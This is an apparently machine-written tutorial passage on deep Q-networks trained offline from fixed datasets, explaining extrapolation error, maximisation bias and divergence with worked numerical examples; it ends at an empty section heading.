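# Deep Q-networks online and offline: learning from a fixed dataset without safeguards

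## How a deep Q-network learns, and what changes when its data are fixed

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each action available to a decision-making program, or agent. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The name also refers to the algorithm that trains the network. DQN belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, without being told which actions are right. Researchers at DeepMind introduced DQN in 2013 for Atari video games, and their agent gathered its own data by playing while it learned.

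Many people who could use such an algorithm cannot let it collect its own experience. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records but be unwilling to let a half-trained program experiment on patients. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline version of the problem as learning from previously collected data, with no further collection during training. Older papers call it "batch" reinforcement learning. An obvious approach is to use DQN itself, with the records in place of the agent's own experience. DQN can run this way, but whether it learns anything good depends on details of the algorithm.

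### States, actions and values

At each time step, the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. In an Atari game, the action is a joystick move and the reward is the change in score. Together, (s, a, r, s′) form a transition, the unit of data for everything that follows.

The theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A single frame of Pong does not satisfy this assumption because it does not show which way the ball is moving. The usual remedy is to treat the last four frames together as the state.

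A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. To compare policies, we reduce each stream of rewards to a single number, the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following some policy from then on. The optimal action value, Q∗(s,a), assumes the best possible policy afterwards. Anyone who knew Q∗ could act optimally without planning ahead, by taking the action with the highest value in each state. This rule is the greedy policy. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

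Q∗(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q∗(s′,a′) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and the expectation E averages over the rewards and next states that may follow. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state with two actions, worth 4 and 10. The maximum is 10, so with γ = 0.9 the first action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

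Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, turns this equation into a learning rule. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After every transition, it moves the entry for (s,a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), taking the values at s′ from the current table. If the entry in the example were 7 and α were 0.1, the update would raise it to 7.3. Bootstrapping means using the agent's own estimate at the next state as part of the target. It lets the agent learn from a single step without waiting for the game to end, but the target is only as accurate as the estimates it uses.

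### The training loop

No table could hold an entry for every possible Atari screen. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images. Its input is a stack of four greyscale frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, and it has one output per action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game). One pass through the network therefore predicts a value for every action, including any never tried in that state.

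Write θ for the network's weights. The algorithm in its now standard form repeats six steps:

1. **Act.** With probability ε the agent takes a random action; otherwise it takes the action with the highest predicted value. This "epsilon-greedy" rule is how DQN explores. In the 2013 experiments ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed at 0.1.
2. **Store.** The agent adds the transition (s, a, r, s′) to a replay buffer. The buffer has a limited size, one million frames in 2013, and new transitions overwrite the oldest.
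3. **Sample.** The algorithm draws a small random batch from the buffer, typically 32 transitions.
4. **Compute targets.** For each transition the target is y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′;θ⁻). The weights θ⁻ belong to a second copy of the network, the target network. If s′ ends the game, the target is just r.
5. **Update.** A gradient step changes θ so as to shrink the error δ = y − Q(s,a;θ).
6. **Copy.** After a set number of updates, the algorithm copies θ into the target network, which then stays frozen until the next copy.

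The measure of error in step 5 is usually the Huber loss. It equals ½δ² when |δ| is at most a threshold κ, and κ(|δ| − ½κ) beyond it, so the gradient stops growing once the error exceeds κ. With κ = 1, the error of 3 in the example above (a target of 10 against a prediction of 7) gives a loss of 2.5, compared with 4.5 for half the squared error. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes the Huber loss as generally interchangeable with others such as mean squared error.

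Step 5 corrects the prediction for only the recorded action. Predictions for the other actions in s may also change, because all the outputs share most of the network's weights, but the step has no targets for them.

Successive frames of a game look almost alike, so training on them in order gives the network long runs of near-duplicates. Sampling randomly from the buffer breaks up these runs. The buffer also lets each transition be used in many updates. Mnih and colleagues also point to feedback between the policy and its data. If the network rates moving left as the best action, the newest data come mostly from the left of the screen. If moving right then becomes the top-rated action, the data shift to the right too, and the network may oscillate or diverge. The buffer reduces this effect by averaging over many past versions of the policy.

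In the 2013 algorithm, the network being trained also computed the targets, so each update changed them. The version that DeepMind published in 2015 added a target network, a frozen copy that computes the targets instead. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents replay and target networks as the two ideas that stabilise DQN.

The results drew wide attention. The 2013 agent used one architecture and almost identical settings for all seven games, and it beat all earlier methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. It averaged 168 points in Breakout, compared with the human's 31, but only 1,705 in Seaquest, compared with the human's 28,010. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games, still describes learning a policy from raw pixels as a major achievement.

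### The same loop with a fixed buffer

To obtain offline DQN, delete steps 1 and 2. Someone fills the buffer before training starts, and the algorithm then samples, computes targets, updates and copies until it stops. The network, the target formula and the loss all stay as they were. Only the data's relation to the learner has changed:

| | Online DQN | Offline DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the actions in the data | The network under training, apart from random exploration | A behaviour policy: a clinician, an older program, another agent, or a mixture |
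| Whether the buffer follows the current policy | Yes, with a delay, as new transitions replace old ones | No, the buffer stays the same however the policy changes |
| When the learned policy first meets the environment | From the first step | After training |

With a fixed dataset, the exploration rate ε no longer affects training. It only determined which transitions entered the buffer, and no new ones are added. A developer therefore can't add an unusual action to the data by raising ε.

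The last row of the table affects how developers can judge progress. During training, Mnih and colleagues tracked the average score per game and the network's highest predicted value in each state, averaged over a fixed set of states. The score fluctuated because small changes in the weights could send the agent to quite different parts of the game, while the average predicted value rose smoothly. A developer working offline without a simulator can measure only the predicted values. If they rise, the policy may be improving or the predictions may be drifting upwards, and the developer cannot tell which from the curve alone. In published experiments, researchers usually do have a simulator and run the policy at intervals to score it, but they don't add the transitions from those runs to the buffer.

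Many training setups fall between the two columns of the table. A program can collect some data, train on it for a while, collect more with the improved policy, and repeat. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, place most modern "off-policy" deep reinforcement learning in this category, which they call growing batch learning. Online DQN is growing batch learning with very small batches. A fixed buffer differs from all of these setups because it receives no new data.

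### Why offline use looked legitimate

An algorithm is off-policy if it can learn about one policy from data that another produced. Q-learning is off-policy because its target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), is computed from the recorded reward, the recorded next state and the current estimates. The target does not include the action that the recorded agent took next or the probability with which it chose a. In principle, Q-learning can therefore learn the values of expert play from data recorded from a poor player. An on-policy method such as SARSA uses the action actually taken in s′ in its target, so it learns the value of the policy that chose the actions.

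Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q∗ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the data include infinitely many trials of every action in every state, and the learning rates for each entry shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The transitions need not be consecutive, so they can come from a shuffled buffer. The result holds however the actions were chosen, as long as these conditions are met.

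The theorem requires infinitely many trials of every state-action pair. Watkins and Dayan concede that this may seem a strong condition, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less, given the randomness the theorem allows. A finite dataset can meet the condition only in a weaker sense. Sampling from it forever revisits every recorded transition infinitely often, but the table entry for a pair absent from the data keeps its initial value.

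Even for the recorded state-action pairs, replay cannot replace new trials. Watkins and Dayan observed that if an agent reused its old experience infinitely often, Q-learning would find the optimal actions for the observed sample of the environment instead of the environment itself. Suppose an action yields 10 points one time in ten, so its true value is 1, but the dataset contains only three tries, one of which yielded the points. Repeated replay brings the estimate to 3.33 and keeps it there. With thousands of tries per pair, the error becomes negligible. The theory therefore supports learning from a fixed dataset, provided that the values are stored in a table and the dataset is large and covers every state-action pair.

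The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning does not carry over to DQN, which uses a neural network instead of a table. Watkins and Dayan themselves warned that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations, and Bista's textbook still lists as a practical pitfall the assumption that tabular convergence transfers to neural networks. A line of work that used function approximators to learn from fixed datasets, well before DQN, encouraged people to try anyway.

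Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, studied an algorithm they called fitted Q iteration. It treats value learning as a series of ordinary regression problems on one set of transitions:

- Start with an estimate Q₀ that is zero everywhere.
- At iteration N, give every recorded pair (s,a) the target r + γ max Qₙ₋₁(s′,a′), where Qₙ₋₁ is the previous iteration's estimate.
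- Fit a regression model to these targets, call the result the new estimate, and repeat.

Fitted Q iteration learns to predict immediate rewards in its first iteration and the best two-step returns in its second, and each further iteration extends the horizon by one step. DQN closely resembles it, because while the target network is frozen, DQN also fits a model to targets from an unchanging function. However, DQN takes only a limited number of gradient steps before updating the target network, whereas fitted Q iteration completes the regression each time.

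Ernst and colleagues made no particular assumption about how the transitions were collected, but to guarantee convergence they had to restrict the regression model. Its predictions must be weighted combinations of the training targets, with weights that do not depend on those targets and whose absolute values sum to one. Nearest-neighbour averaging qualifies, as do some kinds of regression tree. Such a model can never predict a value larger in size than its largest training target, so if no reward exceeds B in size, no estimate can exceed B/(1 − γ). An ordinary neural network has no such bound. In the same experiments, though, a type of tree that did not strictly ensure convergence consistently outperformed one that did, so a method can work well without the guarantee.

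Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, used a small neural network for the regression step. One task was to balance a pole by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. The training data came entirely from random pushes, and each episode ended when the pole fell, after about six steps on average. Riedmiller trained 50 networks for each dataset size and counted a run as successful if the controller kept the pole up for the full 300 seconds in every test. With 50 random episodes, 23 of the 50 runs succeeded; with 100, 44 did; with 200 or more, all did. The method is a close relative of DQN, and it learned entirely offline from data in which the pole never stayed up for long.

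The task suited the method, though, because the state consisted of only two numbers, an angle and an angular velocity, and random pushes tried all three actions around the upright position, where a good controller spends its time. For the other two benchmarks, Riedmiller used a growing dataset, collecting new episodes with the greedy policy of the current network. He recommended this variant when purely random actions cannot produce a reasonable set of experiences. In 2005, the choice between a fixed and a growing dataset thus already depended in practice on whether the data covered the states a good controller visits.

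Mnih and colleagues named neural fitted Q iteration as perhaps the closest earlier work to their own. They objected that each of its iterations passes over the entire dataset, whereas a DQN update uses a small random batch and so takes the same amount of computation however large the buffer grows. This ancestry supports the statement by Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues that DQN is in principle applicable to the batch setting. They also noted that the older algorithms had convergence guarantees only for non-parametric models and no guarantees for the quality of the policy they produced.

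### How off-policy online DQN really is

The Atari results might also seem to be strong evidence, because DQN learned from a buffer of old transitions produced by policies that differed from the one being trained. Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning because replay requires an off-policy method. They reported no divergence in any experiment, despite earlier findings that Q-learning with neural networks, or off-policy learning with function approximation, could diverge.

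But the buffer's contents were never far from the current policy. Once ε had settled at 0.1, the agent chose the action its network rated highest at least nine times in ten, and it took its random actions from states those choices had led to. The buffer kept the latest million frames of a ten-million-frame run and discarded the rest. For a buffer of one million transitions under standard settings, *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) puts the age of the oldest policy represented at 250,000 gradient updates. Every policy in the buffer is still an earlier state of the same network, and new data replace the oldest as the network learns. The same paper's experiments found that performance generally improved when the oldest policy was younger, which suggests that even this much staleness does some harm.

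That paper also uses the replay ratio, which measures how often an agent learns from existing data relative to how often it gathers new experience. Enlarging the buffer does not change the ratio, because the agent still gathers experience and learns at the same rates. With a fixed buffer, the agent gathers no new experience, so the ratio grows without limit as training goes on. If the records came from a clinician, the age of the oldest policy has no meaning, because no version of the network produced the data.

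Fujimoto, Meger and Precup argued that DQN is called "off-policy" because of its connection to Q-learning, but that in practice it combines near-on-policy exploration with a replay buffer, so its training data correlate heavily with the current policy. They predicted that DQN would have trouble learning from data without that correlation because of what they named extrapolation error, in which actions missing from the dataset are given unrealistic values. The Atari successes of 2013 are good evidence that DQN can learn from its own slightly outdated experience, but they don't show how well it learns from data collected by another agent.

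## What a Q-network predicts for actions the data do not show

Extrapolation error is the error in a network's predicted value for a state-action pair that appears rarely or never in the data. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) call the predicted value of an unseen pair "effectively a guess".

The network's guess about an unseen action can also affect its predictions for recorded actions. If the unseen action has the highest predicted value at a recorded next state s′, the maximum in the training target selects it, and the guess becomes part of the target for the recorded pair (s,a). Fujimoto and colleagues (2019) define extrapolation error by this step, in which the error affects a value estimate when the policy selects an unfamiliar action at the next state.

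### Three sources of error

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the error to absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

When the dataset has no record of a state-action pair (absent data), the error in the network's value estimate depends on how much similar data there is and how well the network generalises from it. Without enough similar data, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad.

Model bias arises because the Bellman equation averages over every outcome that could follow an action, but training can average only over the outcomes in the dataset. For example, if an action with a true value of 1 is tried three times and yields 10 once and 0 twice, its estimated value is 3.33. Deterministic environments have no model bias, because a single record of a state-action pair shows its only possible outcome.

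Training mismatch can arise even when every relevant pair is in the data. DQN samples transitions uniformly, so each pair influences the loss in proportion to its frequency in the dataset, regardless of how often the learned policy would choose it. In a dataset with 990 records of drug A and 10 of drug B, an error of 1 on every record of B adds about as much to a squared loss as an error of 0.1 on every record of A. If the learned policy prefers B, it relies on predictions that had little weight in training. Developers can reweight the loss towards the policy's preferred actions, but Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the estimates will still be poor if the dataset lacks those actions.

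### What a table learns from a fixed dataset

The error is easiest to calculate for Q-learning with a table. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that when the algorithm samples from a fixed dataset, the table converges to the optimal values of a different decision process. This process has the same states and actions as the real one, plus one extra state that ends the episode, and the data determine its transitions:

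- For a recorded pair, the probability of each next state is its frequency in the data. If a pair led to one state three times and to another once, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.
- An unseen pair ends the episode at once and pays the value that its table entry had before training.

The rule for unseen pairs describes what the algorithm does. The entries for these pairs never change, so in every target that uses one, the entry's initial value acts as a final reward.

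In an example with γ = 0.9, state 1 has one action, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2. In state 2, the logged action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Another action also ends the episode and has a true reward of 0, but it does not appear in the dataset.

Suppose every table entry starts at 2. Training corrects the entry for the logged action in state 2 to 1, while the entry for the unseen action stays at 2. The maximum in state 2 is therefore 2, and the value of state 1 converges to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The greedy policy takes the unseen action and earns 0. If every entry starts at 0 instead, the same algorithm on the same dataset gives the logged action a value of 1 and leaves the unseen action at 0, so state 1 gets its correct value of 0.9 and the greedy policy is optimal.

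Fujimoto and colleagues also give a formula for the error. Let π be a fixed policy that picks one action in each state. Let Q be the policy's true value and Q̂ its value in the process built from the data, with transition probabilities p and p̂ respectively. The error ε = Q − Q̂ satisfies

ε(s,a) = Σ [p(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a)] [r + γQ̂(s′,π(s′))] + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) ε(s′,π(s′))

where both sums run over the possible next states s′. The first sum is the error that arises at the pair itself, because the data misrepresent what follows it. The second is the discounted error inherited from later states. In the example with entries starting at 2, consider the policy that takes the unseen action. Its error in state 2 is 0 − 2 = −2. The data describe the move from state 1 to state 2 perfectly, so no new error arises there, but state 1 inherits 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. A negative error here means an overestimate.

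For the policy that takes the logged action, the error is zero in both states, even in the table that starts at 2. This is a case of a general result in the same paper. In a deterministic environment, the data suffice to evaluate a policy exactly, whatever the rewards, if and only if the policy never leaves the recorded state-action pairs. Q-learning goes wrong in the example because its maximum includes the value of an unrecorded pair.

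Low initial values in a table thus keep unseen actions from being chosen, even when those actions are better. If the unseen action's true reward were 5, a table starting at 0 would still rank it below the logged action. The initial values must also be low relative to the possible rewards. If the logged action had a reward of −1 and the unseen one −10, a starting value of 0 would make the unseen action look best.

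### Why low initial values do not protect a network

Neural networks usually start with outputs near zero. Where rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible return, so an untrained DQN resembles the safe table. But Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, observed that training quickly changes a network's initial values, including those for state-action pairs outside the data. They wanted untried actions to keep high values so that an online agent would explore them. In a simple regression task, they set the final-layer biases of ten networks to 3 and trained them all on the same points. Away from those points, the trained networks made very different predictions depending on their starting weights.

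The cause is that predictions share weights. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) describes a measure of this sharing, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x,x′) = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(x′)

Suppose a gradient step with learning rate α corrects an error δ at a state-action pair x. The prediction at another pair x′ then changes by about αδK(x,x′), where K(x,x′) = ∇Q(x)·∇Q(x′) and ∇Q(x) lists how much the prediction at x changes with each weight. For a table, K is 1 between an entry and itself and 0 between different entries, while for a network it is usually nonzero between different pairs.

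A network with one hidden unit shows the effect. In some state the unit outputs 1, and the network predicts 0.5 times that output for action a and 0.4 times that output for action b. The data contain only a, with a target of 1. A gradient step with α = 0.5 raises a's weight from 0.5 to 0.75, but it also raises the hidden unit's output from 1 to 1.125, because that too brings the prediction for a closer to its target. The prediction for b therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.45, although the data contain no record of b. If b's weight had been −0.4, the same step would have lowered its prediction, so the direction of the change depends on the weights and not on b's true value.

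These side effects can be large. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) cites an analysis by Lyle and colleagues in which values at new observations depended strongly on the training data, and reducing large errors could interfere significantly with other predictions. The paper also shows that the neural tangent kernel stays constant throughout training in infinitely wide networks. In that idealised case, training never weakens the effect that updating one state-action pair has on the prediction for another, however different their outcomes are.

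Some research suggests that a Q-network's predictions may be reasonable for actions close to those in the data. For networks that take the action as an input, *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound on how far the prediction for an unseen action can differ from that for a nearby recorded action. The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network. The bound applies only to predictions, and two neighbouring actions can have similar predictions but very different returns, for example if turning the wheel slightly further takes a car over a cliff. The actions of an ordinary DQN, such as joystick moves, also have no natural distance between them.

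*Penalizing Infeasible Actions* cites earlier findings that the predictions of networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, soon follow straight lines as inputs move away from the data. A prediction that is rising at the edge of the data can therefore keep rising beyond it.

Generalisation across states can cause the same problem, as Fujimoto and colleagues show with an older method, kernel-based reinforcement learning, which estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded uses of that action in similar states. Their example has two states, A and B, and two actions, press and wait. Pressing in A earns a reward of 1, and all other choices earn 0. The dataset comes from the optimal policy and contains two transitions, from A to B by pressing and from B back to A by waiting.

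With only one record of each action, the method gives pressing the same value in every state, and does the same for waiting. For γ = 0.9 these values are 5.26 and 4.74, which are correct for the recorded pairs. But the greedy policy also presses in B, where pressing earns no reward. A table starting at zero would have learned the optimal policy from the same two records. This method uses only recorded actions in its targets, so the wrong value for pressing in B affects only the choice of action. DQN's targets can also use unrecorded actions.

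### A four-state example

In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) designed a process that lets us calculate the effect of shared weights exactly. Each episode starts in state s₁ and ends in s₃ or s₄, so the agent makes choices only in s₁ and s₂. Rewards are undiscounted.

- In s₁, action a₁ pays 100. It ends the episode with probability 0.99 and leads to s₂ with probability 0.01.
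- In s₁, action a₂ costs 10 and leads to s₂.
- In s₂, action a₁ costs 35 and action a₂ pays 30. Both end the episode.

The correct choices are a₁ in s₁, worth 100 + 0.01 × 30 = 100.3, and a₂ in s₂, worth 30.

The approximator has three weights for four values. It predicts w₁ for a₁ in s₁, w₂ for a₂ in s₁, w₃ for a₂ in s₂ and 1.25w₁ for a₁ in s₂. The predictions for a₁ in the two states therefore rise and fall together, although the true values are 100.3 and −35.

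Training brings w₁ to a compromise value that depends on how often each of these two pairs occurs. In the table below, the share is the proportion of (s₁,a₁) among the records of (s₁,a₁) and (s₂,a₁). The top row gives the true optimal values, and the other rows give the solutions of Santos and colleagues' update equations.

| Share of (s₁,a₁) | a₁ in s₁ | a₂ in s₁ | a₁ in s₂ | a₂ in s₂ | Correct choices |
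|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 100.3 | 20 | −35 | 30 | both |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 20 | −0.5 | 30 | s₂ only |
| 0.5 | 22.1 | 20 | 27.6 | 30 | both |
| 0.6 | 34.9 | 33.6 | 43.6 | 30 | s₁ only |
| 0.7 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 61.3 | 30 | neither |

Santos and colleagues found that the policy is optimal only when the share is between about 0.48 and 0.52. The policy is wrong in s₁ below that range, in s₂ above it, and in both states above about 0.65.

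Bootstrapping explains the last case. With a share of 0.7, the network predicts 61.3 for a₁ in s₂, far above the 30 that a₂ yields. The target for a₂ in s₁ uses this wrong value and becomes −10 + 61.3 = 51.3, which exceeds the 49.0 predicted for a₁. When Santos and colleagues trained on the true optimal values instead of bootstrapped targets, the same data gave predictions in s₁ of 48.8 for a₁ and 20 for a₂, and only the choice in s₂ was wrong.

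All four pairs occur in these datasets, so the errors come from training mismatch. The same equations also cover missing data. Removing every record of a₁ in s₂ makes the share 1. The prediction for a₁ in s₁ becomes 101.3, close to the truth, but the prediction for the unseen pair is 1.25 times as large, 126.6. This raises the predicted value of a₂ in s₁ to 116.6, so the greedy policy takes a₂ and then a₁, and earns −45 instead of 100.3. A table starting at zero would have left the unseen pair at 0, below 30, and learned the optimal policy, but starting all three weights at zero does not prevent the error.

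Santos and colleagues built this process to produce the problem, and a larger network could represent all four values exactly. Capacity does matter for pairs that are in the data. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) replaced parts of Q-learning with exact calculations in eight small environments to study each source of error separately. They found that approximation error was not a major problem when the network had high capacity. But capacity cannot determine the value of a pair missing from the data, so a larger network can fit the three recorded values perfectly and still predict almost anything for the fourth.

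### Errors that are easy to confuse with it

Several other errors also make predicted values wrong, and they need different remedies.

Sampling noise affects recorded pairs too, as in the estimate of 3.33 from three tries. Fujimoto and colleagues include this under model bias, but more tries of the same action reduce it. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) gives an error bound with separate terms for sampling error and for overestimation of actions outside the data. The first term shrinks with the square root of the number of records of the pair, so four times as many records halve it. The second is separate because the network's predictions for actions outside the data have no simple limit.

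Maximisation bias can occur even when the data cover every action equally well. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average, but the larger one is +1 three times in four, so it averages 0.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common remedy, Double DQN, which uses one network to select the action and another to evaluate it. This does not solve the two-state example, because if both tables start at 2, one selects the unseen action and the other also values it at 2.

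The two errors reinforce each other. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error is not necessarily positive, but that combined with maximisation it can produce persistent overestimation. The target uses the highest estimate, so it includes a guess that is too high but usually leaves out one that is too low, because a recorded action has a higher estimate.

A network overfits when it fits random variation in the recorded sample. If an action gave rewards of 0, 0 and 3 in three almost identical states, a sensible prediction might be 1 for each, while an overfitted network would reproduce 0, 0 and 3. Fu and colleagues found overfitting in their experiments by varying the number of gradient steps, and showed that stopping at the right moment improved performance. They could identify that moment because they knew the true values. Developers who don't know them can look for overfitting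 by testing on transitions held out from training, but this can't test predictions for actions that are missing from the dataset.

Finally, the policy may visit states that the data do not contain. A dataset from a careful driver may show only cars near the middle of the lane. If a small steering error takes the learned policy to the verge, every action there is unfamiliar, even those the driver often used elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) distinguishes this shift in states from the shift in actions queried during training. A DQN can query unseen actions from its first update, but because its targets use only next states from the dataset, it does not reach unseen states until it controls the car.

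## How training on a fixed buffer spreads and enlarges the errors

Once a wrong guess about an unseen action enters the training target for a recorded pair, it can spread and grow. The argument rests on four premises:

1. To compute r + γ max Q(s′,a′), DQN evaluates every action in s′, including actions that nobody took there.
2. The maximum favours predictions that are too high.
3. Bootstrapping passes the highest prediction on to the recorded pair (s,a), and from there to the pairs that lead to s.
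4. No later sample contradicts the error, because the buffer never gains a record of the unseen action.

The target formula guarantees that DQN evaluates unseen actions, and a fixed buffer receives no new data to correct the errors. The maximum and bootstrapping can have small or enormous effects, depending on how large the errors are and how strongly the network's predictions influence one another.

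More records of (s,a) do not reduce an error that comes from the estimated value of the next state, s′. Suppose the dataset contains a thousand uses of action a in s, all with a reward of 0 and all leading to s′. The network correctly predicts 0 for the recorded action in s′ but predicts 5 for an unseen one. With γ = 0.99, all thousand targets are 4.95, and the network fits this value closely. Errors can also spread across many steps. With the same γ, an overestimate of 10 in a state 100 steps ahead can add 3.7 to the value of the present action.

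*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) derives a similar formula for inherited error in actor-critic methods, where a separate network chooses the action. It likewise attributes the accumulation of this error to the lack of new data.

### How large maximisation bias can become

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias that the maximum introduces. Suppose all m actions in s′ have the same true value, and the network's errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. Write each error as 2εU − ε, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of m such values of U falls below y with probability yᵐ, so its average is the integral of m·yᵐ from 0 to 1, which is m/(m+1). The largest error therefore averages

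2ε · m/(m+1) − ε = ε(m−1)/(m+1)

The bias is zero for one action, ε/3 for two and 0.895ε for the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick, even though each individual error averages zero.

One maximum adds a bias of c = ε(m−1)/(m+1). If every state along a path adds this bias, the total bias b in a target satisfies b = γ(b + c), so b = γc/(1 − γ). With m = 18, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, b is about 89. DeepMind's Atari agents clip rewards to between −1 and 1, so no true value can exceed 100 at this discount factor, and the bias is almost that large.

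The figure of 89 assumes that all 18 actions are equally good in every state, that the errors are independent and uniform, and that the episode never ends. With 100 steps left, the figure is about 56. If one action is better than the rest by more than 2ε, the maximum always falls on that action and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its upper limit in fine-grained navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and near zero in games with few good moves.

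They also worked out when the bias would ruin a policy. If the only reward is 1, for reaching a goal, values should rise along the path to it. They fall instead if the accumulated bias γc/(1 − γ) exceeds 1, which happens when γ > 1/(1 + c). For five actions and ε = 0.1, the limit is γ = 0.9375. In their simulated robot task, which had five actions and a reward of 1 at the goal, learning with their best function approximator failed completely at γ = 0.98. A less successful approximator often predicted values at least 10 above their targets.

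In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a lower bound on the overestimation without assuming that the errors are independent. If all actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero with mean square C, the maximum over m actions is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). For 18 actions and C = 1/3, the mean square of a uniform error between −1 and 1, the bound is 0.14.

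Gaps in the data can produce the overestimation bias even without noise. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver gave ten actions the same true values and fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at a handful of states. Each action lacked samples at a different pair of neighbouring states. The highest of the ten fitted curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through all the samples, but it was less accurate between them and the overestimates grew.

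A typical offline dataset has more severe gaps, because a behaviour policy may take the same action every time it reaches a state. Suppose the data determine the value of one of 18 equally good actions exactly, and the errors for the other 17 are uniform between −1 and 1. The maximum estimate is then too high by 0.889 on average, compared with 0.895 when all 18 have errors. Even if 17 values are exact and only one action is unseen, the maximum is still too high by 0.25 on average. Adding records of an action that is already well covered therefore does little to reduce the bias from the others.

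Overestimation does not harm the policy if every value is too high by the same amount, because the ranking of the actions stays the same. But the excess usually differs between states, depending on which actions the data lack, so the learned policy may prefer an action because it leads to a state that the data cover poorly.

### A feedback loop through one unseen action

The bias in the calculation above has a limit because the errors have a fixed size. If a network's error for an unseen action grows with the values it learns, the bias may grow without limit.

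Suppose a recorded action a in state s earns a reward of 0 and leads to s′, where the log stops. The only action available in s′ is a′, which would end the episode with a reward of 0, but the dataset has no record of it. Both pairs therefore have a true value of 0. The network predicts w for (s,a) and κw for (s′,a′), where w is a shared weight and κ is a fixed positive number (unrelated to the threshold in the Huber loss). With squared error and learning rate η, each update is

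w ← w + η(γκw − w) = w[1 + η(γκ − 1)]

If γκ is less than 1, w shrinks towards the correct value of 0. If γκ exceeds 1, w grows without limit, because each increase in the prediction raises the target by a larger amount. With γ = 0.99, κ = 1.2 and η = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.0188. Starting from 1, w reaches 6.4 after 100 updates and about 123 million after 1,000, even though every recorded reward is 0.

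A negative w would fall without limit in the same way. But if s′ also has a recorded action whose value is correctly predicted as 0, the maximum uses that 0 instead of the negative estimate, and w returns to 0. A positive w still grows, so taking the maximum only prevents w from falling without limit.

Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, used a similar loop to prove that offline Q-learning with a neural network can diverge to infinity. In their example, the only reward is 1 for taking the best action in the starting state, and the dataset includes that transition. Another recorded action leads through a second state to a third, from which the dataset has no transitions. The network's prediction for the third state is β times its prediction for the second, and both grow without limit if β > 1/γ. The network learns the correct value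 of 1 for the best action, but the growing value of the other path overtakes it. Momentum and the Adam optimiser cannot prevent the divergence, because neither reverses the direction of the update. The proof does not establish how often this divergence happens.

Data about a′ would break the loop. Each sample of (s′,a′) has a target of 0 and changes w by −ηκ²w. If such samples are as frequent as those of (s,a), the combined coefficient is

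γκ − 1 − κ²

This is negative for every κ, with a maximum of γ²/4 − 1, or about −0.75, so w shrinks to 0 as long as the learning rate is not too large. For κ = 1.2, even one corrective sample for every seven samples of (s,a) is enough to make w shrink, and one for every four is enough for any κ.

The correction works because its target is a recorded outcome. If a′ led back to s′ instead of ending the episode, its target would also contain an estimate, and the combined coefficient would be γκ − 1 − (1 − γ)κ². For κ = 1.2 this is 0.17, so w would still diverge. Making w shrink would take 14 samples of (s′,a′) for every sample of (s,a), which an agent would collect if it went round this loop many times per visit.

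### What DQN's components do to the loop

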